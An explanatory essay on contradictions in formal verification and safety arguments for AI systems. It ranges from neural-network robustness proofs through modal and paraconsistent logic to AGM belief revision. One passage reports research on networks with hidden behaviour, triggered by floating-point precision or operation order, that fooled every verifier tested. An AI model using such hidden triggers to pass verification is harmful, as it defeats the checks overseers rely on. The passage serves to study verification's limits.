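# Handling contradictions in formal verification and safety arguments for AI systems

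## What does a contradiction prove, and what does it leave open?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have long used it on hardware and conventional software, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. A safety argument is the broader case that developers make to a regulator, a customer or themselves that a system is safe enough to use. A proof is only one kind of evidence they can offer for it.

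Formal verification and safety arguments both run into contradictions. Two results turn out to be incompatible, or a log records behaviour that a proof had ruled out. Something people relied on must then be false, but the contradiction alone does not show what.

### Verifiers and assurance cases

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification. For a neural network N, the specification has two parts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes them as Φ, a condition on the input, and Ψ, a condition on the output. The verifier has to determine whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ(x).

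In image recognition, researchers often study a property called local robustness. They fix a reference image x₀ and a small number ε. Φ(x) is the condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel value in x differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than ε. Ψ requires the network to give x the same label as x₀. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an image within ε that gets a different label), or is inconclusive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these results as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven.

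Such proofs cover every input within a set range, but none outside it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems about traffic signs. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara trained three small networks to recognise road signs and checked them on German signs of 43 types. For each network they drew three test photographs and set five values of ε, the limit on how much a photograph may change, from 1 to 15, which makes 45 problems. A proof for any one problem covers every permitted change to the photograph, far more images than anyone could test one by one. But solving all 45 would not show whether the networks recognise signs that look unlike those nine photographs.

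An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, it is called a safety case. The top-level claim might be "this car's sign recognition is safe enough for city streets". Narrower claims support it, and these rest on evidence such as test results, road trials, records of how the team built the software, and perhaps a verifier's proof. Few of the steps from the evidence to the top-level claim are deductions. For example, a list of test results does not logically entail that the system is safe enough for city streets.

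### Premises, proofs and explosion

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on but does not prove. A derivation starts from premises, and each step follows a fixed rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. The rules in the Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Basic rules for TFL* also let a reasoner add an assumption for part of a proof and later discharge it, after which nothing in the proof may depend on it.

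A contradiction is a statement together with its negation, and logicians write ⊥ when a proof reaches one. A set of premises is consistent if all of them could be true together, though consistent premises can still be false. Because the rules of proof preserve truth, a proof that reaches ⊥ must have at least one false premise. *Reductio ad Absurdum*, a textbook chapter from Milne Publishing, notes that this guarantee can itself be proved for propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if").

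Reductio, or proof by contradiction, uses the guarantee. Suppose the eight o'clock train left on time. Then nobody could have boarded it here at ten past. But Ana did board it here at ten past, so the train did not leave on time. The first step makes an assumption in order to refute it, and the last step discharges that assumption. (Proof systems differ on which versions of the last step they allow.) The argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. If Ana's watch was a quarter of an hour fast, the reasoning is still valid, but the train may have left on time.

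In classical logic, a contradiction also implies every statement, a result logicians call explosion. One reason is the definition of implication. Premises imply a conclusion when no possible case makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No case makes contradictory premises true, so they meet this definition for any conclusion.

Under classical rules, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces a short derivation of this result to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Suppose someone holds both that a network answered "stop" and that it did not. The first statement implies that either the network answered "stop" or the car can fly. The second rules out the first alternative, so the car can fly. The same steps can prove both that the car is safe and that it is unsafe, so neither proof is evidence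 about its safety. This is why nobody using classical rules can simply note a contradiction and carry on.

Some logicians reject explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement, and they have a fair point that people don't reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron orbits without radiating energy, even though the theory includes Maxwell's equations, which require it to radiate. Physicists did not conclude from this that every claim about electrons was true. Large databases also contain contradictions, caused by typing errors and multiple sources, that no general procedure is certain to find. Paraconsistent logics, which reject explosion, keep such a contradiction from making every answer unreliable, but they don't determine which entry is wrong.

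### Four statements about a stop sign

Consider a car whose camera feeds a sign-recognition network, and four statements about it.

1. A verifier has proven that the network N answers "stop" on every image within distance ε of a reference image x₀.
2. The camera image x lies within ε of x₀.
3. The deployed network is the verified one.
4. According to the log, the deployed network answered "go" on x.

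Statements 1 and 4 need a strict reading. A faulty proof is no proof, so statement 1 is true only if N really does answer "stop" on all those images. Statement 4 likewise counts as true only if the log is right. Write D for the deployed network. The derivation is then short:

- From 1 and 2: N(x) = stop.
- From that and 3: D(x) = stop.
- From 4: D(x) = go, so D(x) ≠ stop.
- Hence ⊥.

The four cannot all be true. Any three of them can, and it is worth going through how.

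Statement 1 might be the only false statement. Verifiers can have bugs, and one may have reported a proof even though a counterexample existed. In that case, the network does output "go" on an image within ε, as the log records.

It is also possible that the proof is correct and the image lies outside the range. The distance used here depends on the most altered pixel, so a patch of glare in one corner is enough to put x beyond ε even if the rest of the picture is identical. An engineer could also believe statement 2 when it is false because they compared x with the wrong reference photograph.

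Statement 3 is the easiest to take for granted. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers analyse an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations matters. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 when calculated from left to right and as 1 when the subtraction is done first. Read strictly, statement 3 is therefore almost never true, but the argument only needs the differences to be too small to change the label. One would usually expect them to be, but Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular precision or order of operations triggers, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

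Finally, the log may be wrong. The network may have answered "stop" on x, but if the log's clock runs one frame late, the log pairs x with the network's answer to the next image.

The four statements therefore form a conflict set, meaning that they cannot all be true. The set is minimal because dropping any one statement removes the conflict. The contradiction refutes the conjunction "1 and 2 and 3 and 4". Of the sixteen possible combinations of true and false, it rules out the one in which all four statements are true and leaves the other fifteen open.

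The derivation also lets anyone who is already certain of three of the statements refute the fourth. If a verification engineer and a fleet operator both trust the distance measurement and the deployment record, the engineer may trust the proof and validly conclude that the log is wrong, while the operator may trust the log and validly conclude that the proof is faulty.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made the same observation about laboratory work. A physicist always tests a group of hypotheses together. When the prediction fails, at least one of them is unacceptable, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (Duhem, quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this holist underdetermination. In the stop-sign case, retraction means withdrawing a premise so that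 the others no longer yield a contradiction. Choosing which premise to withdraw requires grounds from outside the derivation, such as a second verifier's result or a check of the log's clock. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed methods for making this choice.

### Refuted assumptions, conflicting beliefs and contrary evidence

In a reductio, the reasoner sets out to derive a contradiction from an assumption. Nobody needs to believe the assumption, and refuting it adds to what the reasoner knows. In the stop-sign case, however, somebody believed each of the four statements, perhaps with good reason, and now has to give one up without having decided in advance which it would be.

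The same derivation can lead people to reject different assumptions. Milne Publishing recounts Galileo's argument against actual infinities. Suppose there are infinitely many natural numbers and infinitely many squares. Each number pairs with exactly one square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9), so the two collections are the same size. Yet every square is a natural number, while many natural numbers, such as 2, 3 and 5, are not squares, so there are more natural numbers than squares. Galileo rejected the assumption that actual infinities exist. Georg Cantor, the inventor of set theory, later kept the infinities and the pairing test, but denied that a collection must be larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. Most mathematicians now side with Cantor.

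Galileo's steps were valid, but he misjudged which of his premises was secure. Anyone who uses a reductio in a safety argument takes the same risk, because a reductio succeeds only if its other premises are more certain than the assumption it is meant to refute.

Evidence against a claim often doesn't contradict it. Suppose the log entry concerns a different image y, a stop sign in heavy rain, well outside ε. The proof never covered y, so Statement 1 is unaffected and no statement has to be given up. But the claim that the car reads stop signs reliably is now less likely to be true, and how much less depends on how often the car will meet rain like that. Calling the claim refuted would be an overreaction, but dismissing y because the proof still holds would be a worse mistake. If the developers had claimed that the network recognises every stop sign, y would have refuted that claim.

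A difference between two kinds of argument explains this. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, and adding a premise never invalidates the deduction. When the log entry is added to statements 1 to 3, "D(x) = stop" still follows from them. Its negation now follows too, so at least one of the premises must be false.

A defeasible argument supports a conclusion that may still turn out false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock holds that ordinary perception is enough to discredit the long tradition of accepting only deductively valid reasoning as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Something looks red, so one presumes that it is red. Then one learns that all the light in the room is red. The thing still looks red and no premise has turned out false, but the presumption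 has lost its support.

Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, such as a road trial in which the car drove past stop signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If the team discovers that its test photographs were also in the training data, the good test score no longer shows much, though the discovery isn't evidence that the car performs badly.

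Real disputes mix the two kinds of argument. The step from the four statements to ⊥ is deductive, but people believe each statement on defeasible grounds. For instance, a matching checksum is a good reason to think that the car runs the verified network, because it shows that the file is the same. But the car's processor could still add the numbers in an order that changes the label.

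## How does proof by contradiction work in modal and other proof systems?

### Two rules of reductio

In the argument about the eight o'clock train, a contradiction showed that an assumption was false. Many proofs by contradiction instead assume that a statement is false, reach a contradiction and conclude that the statement is true. These are separate rules, and some logics have only the first.

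Let Γ stand for the premises and any other assumptions still in force, and write Γ ⊢ A when there is a proof of A from Γ. The rules are then:

- Negation introduction: if Γ, A ⊢ ⊥, then Γ ⊢ ¬A.
- Classical reductio: if Γ, ¬A ⊢ ⊥, then Γ ⊢ A.

Intuitionistic logic comes from a school of mathematics in which proving that something exists means showing how to construct it. It treats ¬A as shorthand for A → ⊥, "A implies a contradiction", so negation introduction follows almost immediately. *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Supporting Categorical Semantics* (2025) derives it in three lines. It assumes that φ and ψ together imply ⊥, infers that ψ alone implies φ → ⊥, and rewrites φ → ⊥ as ¬φ.

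If the assumption is ¬A, the same rule gives ¬¬A, but intuitionistic logic does not allow the further step from ¬¬A to A. *Classical logic and intuitionistic logic* (2016) describes natural deduction, the style of proof that introduces and removes each logical word by its own rules, as "naturally intuitionistic". The basic rules of natural deduction prove neither ¬¬A → A nor "A or not A". Classical logic requires an addition to these rules, such as classical reductio.

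The difference matters most for claims of existence. Suppose an engineer assumes that no image within ε of a reference image gets the wrong label, and derives a contradiction. By classical reductio, some image does get the wrong label, even if the proof doesn't identify it. An intuitionist accepts only that it is impossible for no such image to exist. Either conclusion shows that the network is not robust around the reference image, but the engineer needs the mislabeled image itself to find out what went wrong.

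Intuitionistic logic is no more relaxed than classical logic about contradictions themselves, since it keeps explosion.

### Keeping track of assumptions

In the stop-sign case, a reasoner could use any three of the four statements to refute the fourth. A smaller version shows how the rules permit this. Let P be "the car runs the verified network" and Q be "the car answers 'stop' on this image". We get P → Q from the verifier's proof, P from the deployment record, and ¬Q from the log.

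The logician E. J. Lemmon popularised a proof layout in which each line lists the assumptions it depends on, called its assumption set. A line that introduces an assumption lists itself.

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | P → Q | assumption |
| 2 | 2 | ¬Q | assumption |
| 3 | 3 | P | assumption |
| 1, 3 | 4 | Q | from lines 1 and 3 |

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The textbook chapter *Sentential Logic* (2022) states that, given a statement and its denial, the reasoner may deny "any assumption appearing in the proof". The new line depends on every assumption behind the two contradictory lines except the one just denied. Here the rule allows three options for line 5.

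| Assumption discharged | Conclusion | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (P) | ¬P: the car runs some other network | 1, 2 |
| 2 (¬Q) | Q: the car answered "stop" and the log is wrong | 1, 3 |
| 1 (P → Q) | ¬(P → Q): the verifier's result is false | 2, 3 |

The textbook works through only the first, the familiar argument that denies P because Q is false. The second adds nothing new, because Q was already derived on line 4 from the same two assumptions. The third is just as valid as the first, though it looks odd because people rarely think of testing an "if … then" statement.

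This layout enters all three statements as assumptions, without marking P as a supposition made for the sake of argument or the other two as firm premises. The reasoner separates them only by choosing which to discharge, and the assumption set lists the ones the conclusion still depends on. The line "¬P, resting on 1 and 2" therefore shows that the conclusion is only as reliable as the verifier's proof and the log.

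### Necessity and possible worlds

The statements so far have been about one car and one image, but safety claims usually cover many situations, including ones that never arise. Modal logic was built for such statements. It adds the symbols □ and ◇, where □A means "necessarily A" and ◇A means "possibly A".

A model of modal logic has a collection of possible worlds, which are alternative ways for things to be, and a relation between them. When the relation links w to u, we call u accessible from w. □A is true at w if A is true at every world accessible from w, and ◇A is true at w if A is true at one or more of those worlds. So ◇A means the same as ¬□¬A.

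A world can be something ordinary, such as a moment on a car's journey. If the worlds accessible from each moment are the moments that might come next, □A means that A will hold next whatever happens. In a logic of rules, □A means that the rules require A. In other logics, □A can mean "A will always hold" or "A is provable".

The system K, named after Saul Kripke, places no condition on which worlds are accessible from which. It has all the rules of classical propositional logic plus two for □. Open Logic Project's *Natural deduction for ML* points out that K does not allow the step from □A to A, because a world need not be accessible from itself. This is right when □ means "it is required that", since a driver can be required to stop and fail to do so, but it would be strange if □ meant "necessarily".

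### Strict subproofs

An ordinary subproof starts with an assumption and lasts until the reasoner discharges it, and any line from outside may be used inside it. To prove that something is necessary, the modal logic K uses a strict subproof, which starts with no assumption. *Basic Derivation Rules for Modal Logic* (Mattey, 2005) explains this as reasoning about an arbitrary world accessible from the home world. Only lines that begin with □ may enter from outside, and the reasoner drops that □ when bringing them in. This is safe because if □A is true at the home world, A is true at every world accessible from it. If the reasoner derives a statement B inside the strict subproof, and B depends on no open assumption, they may close the subproof and write □B outside.

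Reductio works inside a strict subproof just as it does anywhere else. Mattey's proof that contradictions are necessarily false, □¬(P ∧ ¬P), is an example (∧ means "and"):

1. Open a strict subproof.
2. Inside it, assume P ∧ ¬P.
3. From line 2, P.
4. Also from line 2, ¬P. These contradict each other.
5. Discharge the assumption and conclude ¬(P ∧ ¬P).
6. Close the strict subproof and conclude □¬(P ∧ ¬P).

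The proof used no outside assumptions, so its result needs no premises. The following argument, by contrast, goes wrong. Let P be "the road is dry".

1. Premise: P.
2. Open a strict subproof.
3. Inside it, assume ¬P.
4. Bring in P from line 1. This is the error.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so discharge ¬P and conclude P.
6. Close the strict subproof and conclude □P.

This argument would make every true statement necessary. A model with two worlds shows that its conclusion does not follow. Let w₁ be the only world accessible from w, and let P be true at w and false at w₁. Then □P is false at w even though P is true there. P and ¬P at line 5 do not contradict each other, because they describe different worlds.

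In K, a boxed line can go only one strict subproof deep, because □A at a world covers the worlds accessible from it but not the worlds accessible from those. The stronger system S4 lets □A enter a strict subproof with its box, and S5, which suits a notion of necessity on which every world is accessible from every other, also lets in ¬□A. This allows new reductio arguments. For instance, to derive □A from ◇□A, the Open Logic Project assumes ¬□A, carries it into a strict subproof and concludes □¬□A. This contradicts the premise ◇□A, which is short for ¬□¬□A, so □A follows. The proof fails in K because ¬□A cannot enter the subproof. The argument therefore depends on which worlds are accessible from which, though none of its lines mentions this.

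Experts have got these rules wrong too. Salmón (1994), in *Modal Logic Kalish-and-Montague Style*, traces the first rules for carrying statements into strict subproofs to a 1952 textbook by Frederic Fitch. He also notes that Jordan Howard Sobel's 1979 natural deduction system for S5 was unsound, meaning it could lead from truths to a falsehood, and that Sobel later corrected it. A contradiction in a new proof system may therefore come from a fault in its rules.

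### Conflicting requirements

Suppose a traffic code requires cars to stop at a certain line, and another clause of the same code requires them not to stop there because the line lies across a tram track. Read □ as "the code requires that", and let A be "the car stops at the line". The code then supplies □A and □¬A. One might expect a contradiction, but □¬A is not the negation of □A. The negation would be ¬□A, "the code does not require the car to stop". In K the two requirements lead to this:

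1. Premises: □A and □¬A.
2. Open a strict subproof and bring in A and ¬A.
3. These give ⊥.
4. Close the strict subproof and conclude □⊥.

In K, the premises □A and □¬A together entail □⊥ but not ⊥. If □A is read as "the code requires A", the worlds accessible from w are those in which everyone does all that the code in force at w requires, and □⊥ means that there are no such worlds. In that case □A and □¬A are both true at w, because no accessible world makes either A or ¬A false. The two premises are therefore consistent, and they describe a code that nobody can obey.

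Explosion still applies inside the box. Once the strict subproof reaches ⊥, any statement follows there, so we can also derive that the code requires cars to fly. K prevents this from spreading to statements about what is actually the case, but K is now useless for working out what the code requires.

The system D adds the condition that every world has at least one accessible world. *Natural deduction proofs for modal propositional logic* obtains D from K by adding a single rule, which derives ◇A from □A. In D, unlike in K, □A and □¬A contradict each other, because □A gives ◇A, which means ¬□¬A. Logicians often use D for duties and permissions, on the view that a genuine set of duties must be possible to fulfil.

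An engineer who derives ⊥ in D can doubt either of the two clauses or D's assumption that somebody can satisfy the code. D makes that assumption before anyone has checked it. K therefore seems better for a draft list of requirements, because the engineer is still trying to find out whether anyone can satisfy the list. D is more natural once there is independent reason to think that the requirements are compatible.

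### Contradictions that cross between worlds

Unlike strict subproofs, labelled systems name the world that each formula is about. They write x : A for "A is true at world x" and x < y for "x sees y". Negri finds precursors of the idea as early as Stig Kanger's work in 1957. In *Labelled Propositional Modal Logics* (1996), Basin, Matthews and Viganò used labels to implement a large family of modal logics, including K and D, within one framework.

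Labels identify the world where a contradiction occurs, but a contradiction at one world can refute an assumption about another. *Labeled Natural Deduction Systems for a Family of Tense Logics* (Viganò and Volpe, 2008) presents a system for reasoning about time in which an assumption x : ¬A that leads to ⊥ at another world y can be discharged to give x : A. This is sound because ⊥ is true at no world. For example, if an assumption about Monday leads to a contradiction about Tuesday, the assumption cannot be true together with the other premises.

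Without this freedom, □ and ◇ would come apart. A proof by Martini, Masini and Zorzi (2020), in *From 2-sequents and Linear Nested Sequents to Natural Deduction*, shows why. Their system has separate rules for ◇, so it has to prove that ¬□¬A implies ◇A. In the notation used here, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take x : ¬□¬A as given, and assume x : ¬◇A.
2. Let y be any world that x sees, and assume y : A.
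3. Then x : ◇A, which contradicts the assumption in step 1. So there is a contradiction at x.
4. Discharge the assumption about y and conclude y : ¬A.
5. Since y could be any world that x sees, x : □¬A.
6. This contradicts x : ¬□¬A.
7. Discharge x : ¬◇A and conclude x : ◇A.

In step 4, a contradiction at x refutes an assumption about y. Step 7 is classical reductio. Martini and colleagues make their systems intuitionistic by deleting that rule, and without it the proof would end at x : ¬¬◇A. They also show that every proof in the intuitionistic systems can be rewritten without detours, so the rules alone never produce ⊥. They extend this result to the classical systems by translation. If a proof using these rules reaches a contradiction, then, the rules themselves are not the source.

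Moving contradictions between worlds does not undo what K achieved for the traffic code, because the proof now also depends on an assumption about how the worlds are connected. Given x : □A, x : □¬A and x < y, both A and ¬A are true at y, and the resulting ⊥ can be moved back to x. A reasoner who discharges x < y in the usual way for □ gets x : □⊥, as before. Viganò and Volpe's system also lets the reasoner reject x < y. They call their ⊥ a "universal falsum" because a contradiction about what is true at some world can also refute a claim about how the worlds are connected. Since y could be any world, it follows that no world is accessible from x, and the code is impossible to obey. D rules this out because it requires every world to have at least one world accessible from it.

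### Premises that hold in every situation

An engineer who writes "the camera works" at the top of a safety argument usually means that it works in every situation the argument covers. In a proof by contradiction, such a premise behaves differently from a premise about one situation.

*Logic of the Ontological Argument* (2022) distinguishes two senses of "A follows from Σ" in modal logic. In the local sense, A is true at every world where all the statements in Σ are true. In the global sense, if all the statements in Σ are true at every world of a model, so is A.

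Local and global consequence differ over necessitation, the step from A to □A. *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic* (Wen, 2020) includes confusion about this step. Necessitation is locally invalid, since "it is raining today" does not imply that it is raining of necessity. It is globally valid because if A is true at every world, it is true at every world accessible from any given world. *Modal Logic via Global Consequence* (2019) therefore allows necessitation on premises under the global meaning and forbids it under the local one. Necessitation is often the only difference between the two. *On the Minimum Many-Valued Modal Logic over a Finite Residuated Lattice* (2008), which studies logics with more than two truth values, finds that adding necessitation to local consequence produces exactly global consequence when accessibility between worlds does not come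 in degrees.

Negation introduction can fail when premises are global, meaning that they are assumed true at every world. Let the worlds be moments, with the possible next moments accessible from each one, and let p be "the camera works". Then ¬□p means that the camera might not be working at the next moment. The global premises p and ¬□p are contradictory, because if p is true at every moment, so is □p. By negation introduction, ¬□p on its own should then imply ¬p. But this inference is invalid, because a camera can be working now even if, at every moment, it might not be working at the next.

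The formula ¬p does not follow from ¬□p, as a model with two worlds, u and v, shows. Let p mean that the camera works. The camera works at u and has failed permanently at v. From u it may keep working or fail, so both worlds are accessible from u. It cannot recover from failure, so only v is accessible from v. Since v is accessible from both worlds and p is false there, ¬□p is true at both. But p is true at u, so ¬p is false there even though the premise ¬□p holds throughout the model.

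The contradiction refutes the claim that the camera works at every moment. It follows that there is some moment when the camera does not work, but not that this is one, let alone that the camera never works. Someone who has just refuted an operating assumption could easily mistake the result for one of these stronger claims.

Negation introduction fails under global consequence because it is a special case of the deduction theorem, which also fails. The theorem states that if B follows from Γ and A, then A → B follows from Γ alone. Negation introduction is the case where B is ⊥, since ¬A is short for A → ⊥. The theorem fails because □p follows globally from p, but p → □p is false at u. Wen reports that logicians have argued over whether modal logic has a deduction theorem, and he lists six definitions of consequence from the literature. One, from the logician Melvin Fitting, separates the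 premises into a global group, to which necessitation may be applied, and a local group, to which it may not. Each group has its own deduction theorem. Wen says that few authors have adopted this definition because it looks so unlike the usual ones. The separation still seems worthwhile in a safety argument, because the writer must state which premises are meant to hold in every situation.

### Reductio without explosion

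Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, but dropping that one rule is not enough. Suppose the records contain both B and ¬B, and let A be any statement at all. *Sentential Logic* includes a proof of this shape:

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | assumption |
| 2 | 2 | B | assumption |
| 3 | 3 | ¬B | assumption |
| 2, 3 | 4 | ¬A | lines 2 and 3 conflict; discharge 1 |

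Statement A had nothing to do with the conflict, but the rule lets us deny any assumption in the proof. In a classical system this does no extra harm, because explosion would give ¬A anyway. In a paraconsistent logic it is a serious problem, because one inconsistent pair of log entries would be enough to refute any claim about the car. If the logic also has classical reductio, starting from ¬A instead of A proves A, which brings back full explosion.

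Minimal logic is intuitionistic logic without explosion, the rule that every statement follows from a contradiction. *A Proof in Coq that Core Logic is not Paraconsistent* (Vidal-Rosset, 2026) shows in a short derivation that every negated statement still follows from a contradiction in minimal logic.

The obvious remedy is to let reasoners discharge an assumption only if the contradiction depends on it, but this rule is easy to get around. It would block line 4 in the table above, because lines 2 and 3 do not depend on line 1. However, a reasoner can combine lines 1 and 2 into A ∧ B and then derive B from it. This second copy of B depends on lines 1 and 2 and contradicts line 3, so the reasoner may discharge A after all. A restriction that works must also rule out proofs that join two statements only to separate them again.

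Core logic, which the philosopher Neil Tennant developed from the late 1980s, has no rule for adding unused assumptions. Tennant claims that in his system a contradiction does not imply every statement, or even every negated statement. Vidal-Rosset disputes this with a proof that he has checked in Coq, a program for verifying mathematical arguments. The proof derives a contradiction from two hypotheses. The first is Tennant's claim that A and ¬A do not imply an arbitrary B. The second is that if Core logic cannot prove B from A and some further premises, it also cannot prove B when (A → B) → B replaces A. Vidal-Rosset concludes that Tennant must give up his claim, but a defender of Core logic could accept every checked step and reject the second hypothesis instead. Vidal-Rosset's own formalisation gives a reason to do so, because Tennant's claim holds and the second hypothesis fails in the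 fragment of Core logic that he studies.

Lycke (2009), in *Fitch–Style Natural Deduction for Modal Paralogics*, argues that people often have no choice but to live with contradictions, because an inconsistent theory or body of law can still be the best one available. The traffic code with the tram track is a fair example. Its clauses about speed limits are still good, and drivers need to know what they require. In K, the contradiction at one junction makes the code require everything, whereas in Lycke's modal logics □A and □¬A can both hold without implying every □B.

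Lycke's weakest system gives up many ordinary inferences. In it, the truth of "not A" is independent of the truth of A, so both can be true, or neither. Double negation no longer holds, nor does the step from "not both p and q" to "not both q and p". Even A together with "if A then B" does not guarantee B, because Lycke's truth condition makes the conditional true whenever "not A" is true. Lycke also describes stronger systems that restore some of these inferences. The more serious problem for safety is that in any logic that lets A and "not A" be true together, a proof that the car stops does not rule out that it fails to stop. That may be tolerable for someone consulting a flawed traffic code until the town amends it, but the purpose of verifying the car's braking is to rule out that failure.

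## Which premise should be given up?

### Neptune and Vulcan

A team that has to show that a car brakes safely cannot leave a contradiction in its records, so it has to withdraw a premise. Duhem had argued that a failed prediction in physics does not show which hypothesis is wrong. In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this point to everything people believe. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only along its edges, and he argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of the others. He thought that even the laws of logic were open to revision.

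The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the premise that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit too, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan does not exist. The mechanics was wrong, and nobody could explain the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein's general theory of relativity. The astronomers reasoned the same way both times, and they could not have told from the failed predictions alone which premise was wrong in each case.

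The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that people can keep any belief, not that doing so is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that standards of reasonable revision are beliefs too, and therefore part of the web. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters less to an engineer, who can take ordinary standards for granted and use them to judge which premises can reasonably be given up. By those standards, it would be unreasonable to save a verifier's proof by supposing that someone had forged every log in the fleet. Quine thought that people usually change as few beliefs as they can, and choose the least central ones. The formal theories start from much the same idea.

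### The AGM theory

The dominant formal theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing a clause achieves nothing if the remaining clauses still imply it.

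AGM represents a person's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains everything that follows from them. Nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs, so it is best to think of K as what the person is committed to. Three operations change K. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

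Contraction is the difficult operation. Suppose some engineers believe statements 1 to 3 about the stop sign: the proof is correct, the image lies within ε, and the car runs the verified network. They therefore also believe the conclusion s, that the car answered "stop" on x. To give up s, they need to remove enough beliefs that the rest do not imply it, but no more than necessary. A remainder is a subset of the beliefs that does not imply s, but would if any of the removed beliefs were added back. If we consider only the three premises, the remainders are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

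In partial meet contraction, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the engineers keep the statements that appear in all of them. If they pick only {1, 3}, they give up statement 2. If they cannot decide between {1, 3} and {2, 3}, they keep only statement 3.

Picking a single remainder loses the least, but with full belief sets it forces the engineers to take a position on every statement, however unrelated, once they learn that s is false. Let q be the statement "it rained in Lisbon yesterday". Anyone who believes s is committed to both "s or q" and "s or not q". A remainder cannot contain both, because together they imply s. But it must contain one of them. If adding "s or q" would bring back s, then the remainder already implies "if q then s", which is equivalent to "s or not q". When the engineers learn that the car did not answer "stop", they must therefore conclude either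 that it rained in Lisbon or that it did not, depending on which of the two they kept.

Keeping only what all the remainders share has the opposite problem, because it discards too much. Engineers who do this and then learn that s is false keep only "not s" and its consequences, and lose everything else, including the car's braking distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of revision still satisfies the AGM postulates, and that later work has added conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

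The AGM postulates for contraction state what the result should be like, whatever method produces it.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p contains all its own consequences |
| Success | K ÷ p does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K |
| Vacuity | If K did not imply p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent statements give the same contraction |
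| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything that was in K |

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations on belief sets that satisfy all six are exactly the partial meet contractions.

Once contraction is in place, the Levi identity defines revision:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a new statement, first give up its negation and then add the statement. Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, also give the Harper identity, which defines contraction from revision:

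K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

You can give up p by working out what you would believe if you learned that p is false, and keeping only the current beliefs you would still hold.

### Ranking beliefs

None of this determines which remainder is best. Booth and Meyer stress that propositional logic alone does not give unique answers, so a theory of belief change has to add something to it. Gärdenfors added a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which beliefs that are more useful in inquiry or deliberation are more entrenched. The least entrenched beliefs are given up first.

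If p entails q, the ranking must treat q as at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p. The conjunction "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part, since rejecting that part is enough to reject the conjunction.

Unless p is a logical truth, a belief q survives a contraction by p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In 1988 Adam Grove proved that this rule amounts to ranking possible worlds by how close they are to what the person believes. A person who gives up p keeps the beliefs that are true in all the closest worlds where p is false. Suppose the engineers think that if the car did not answer "stop", someone probably compared x with the wrong reference photograph. Then in the closest worlds where s is false, statement 2 is false and statements 1 and 3 are true, so the engineers give up statement 2 and keep the other two.

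Gärdenfors suggested generally ranking natural laws above single facts because they explain more. Explanatory power seems a poor guide for a safety argument. It favours the proof, because statement 1 covers a vast number of images and the log entry covers one. But a proof's usefulness is no evidence that the verifier is free of bugs, and a team that has spent months on a proof is bound to find it useful. Engineers would do better to rank statements by reliability, using evidence such as how often this verifier has reported false proofs and how often the fleet's clocks run late.

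### Recovery and belief bases

Logicians dispute recovery more than any other postulate. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had a child. They then learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. By recovery, they must now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for either is the novel.

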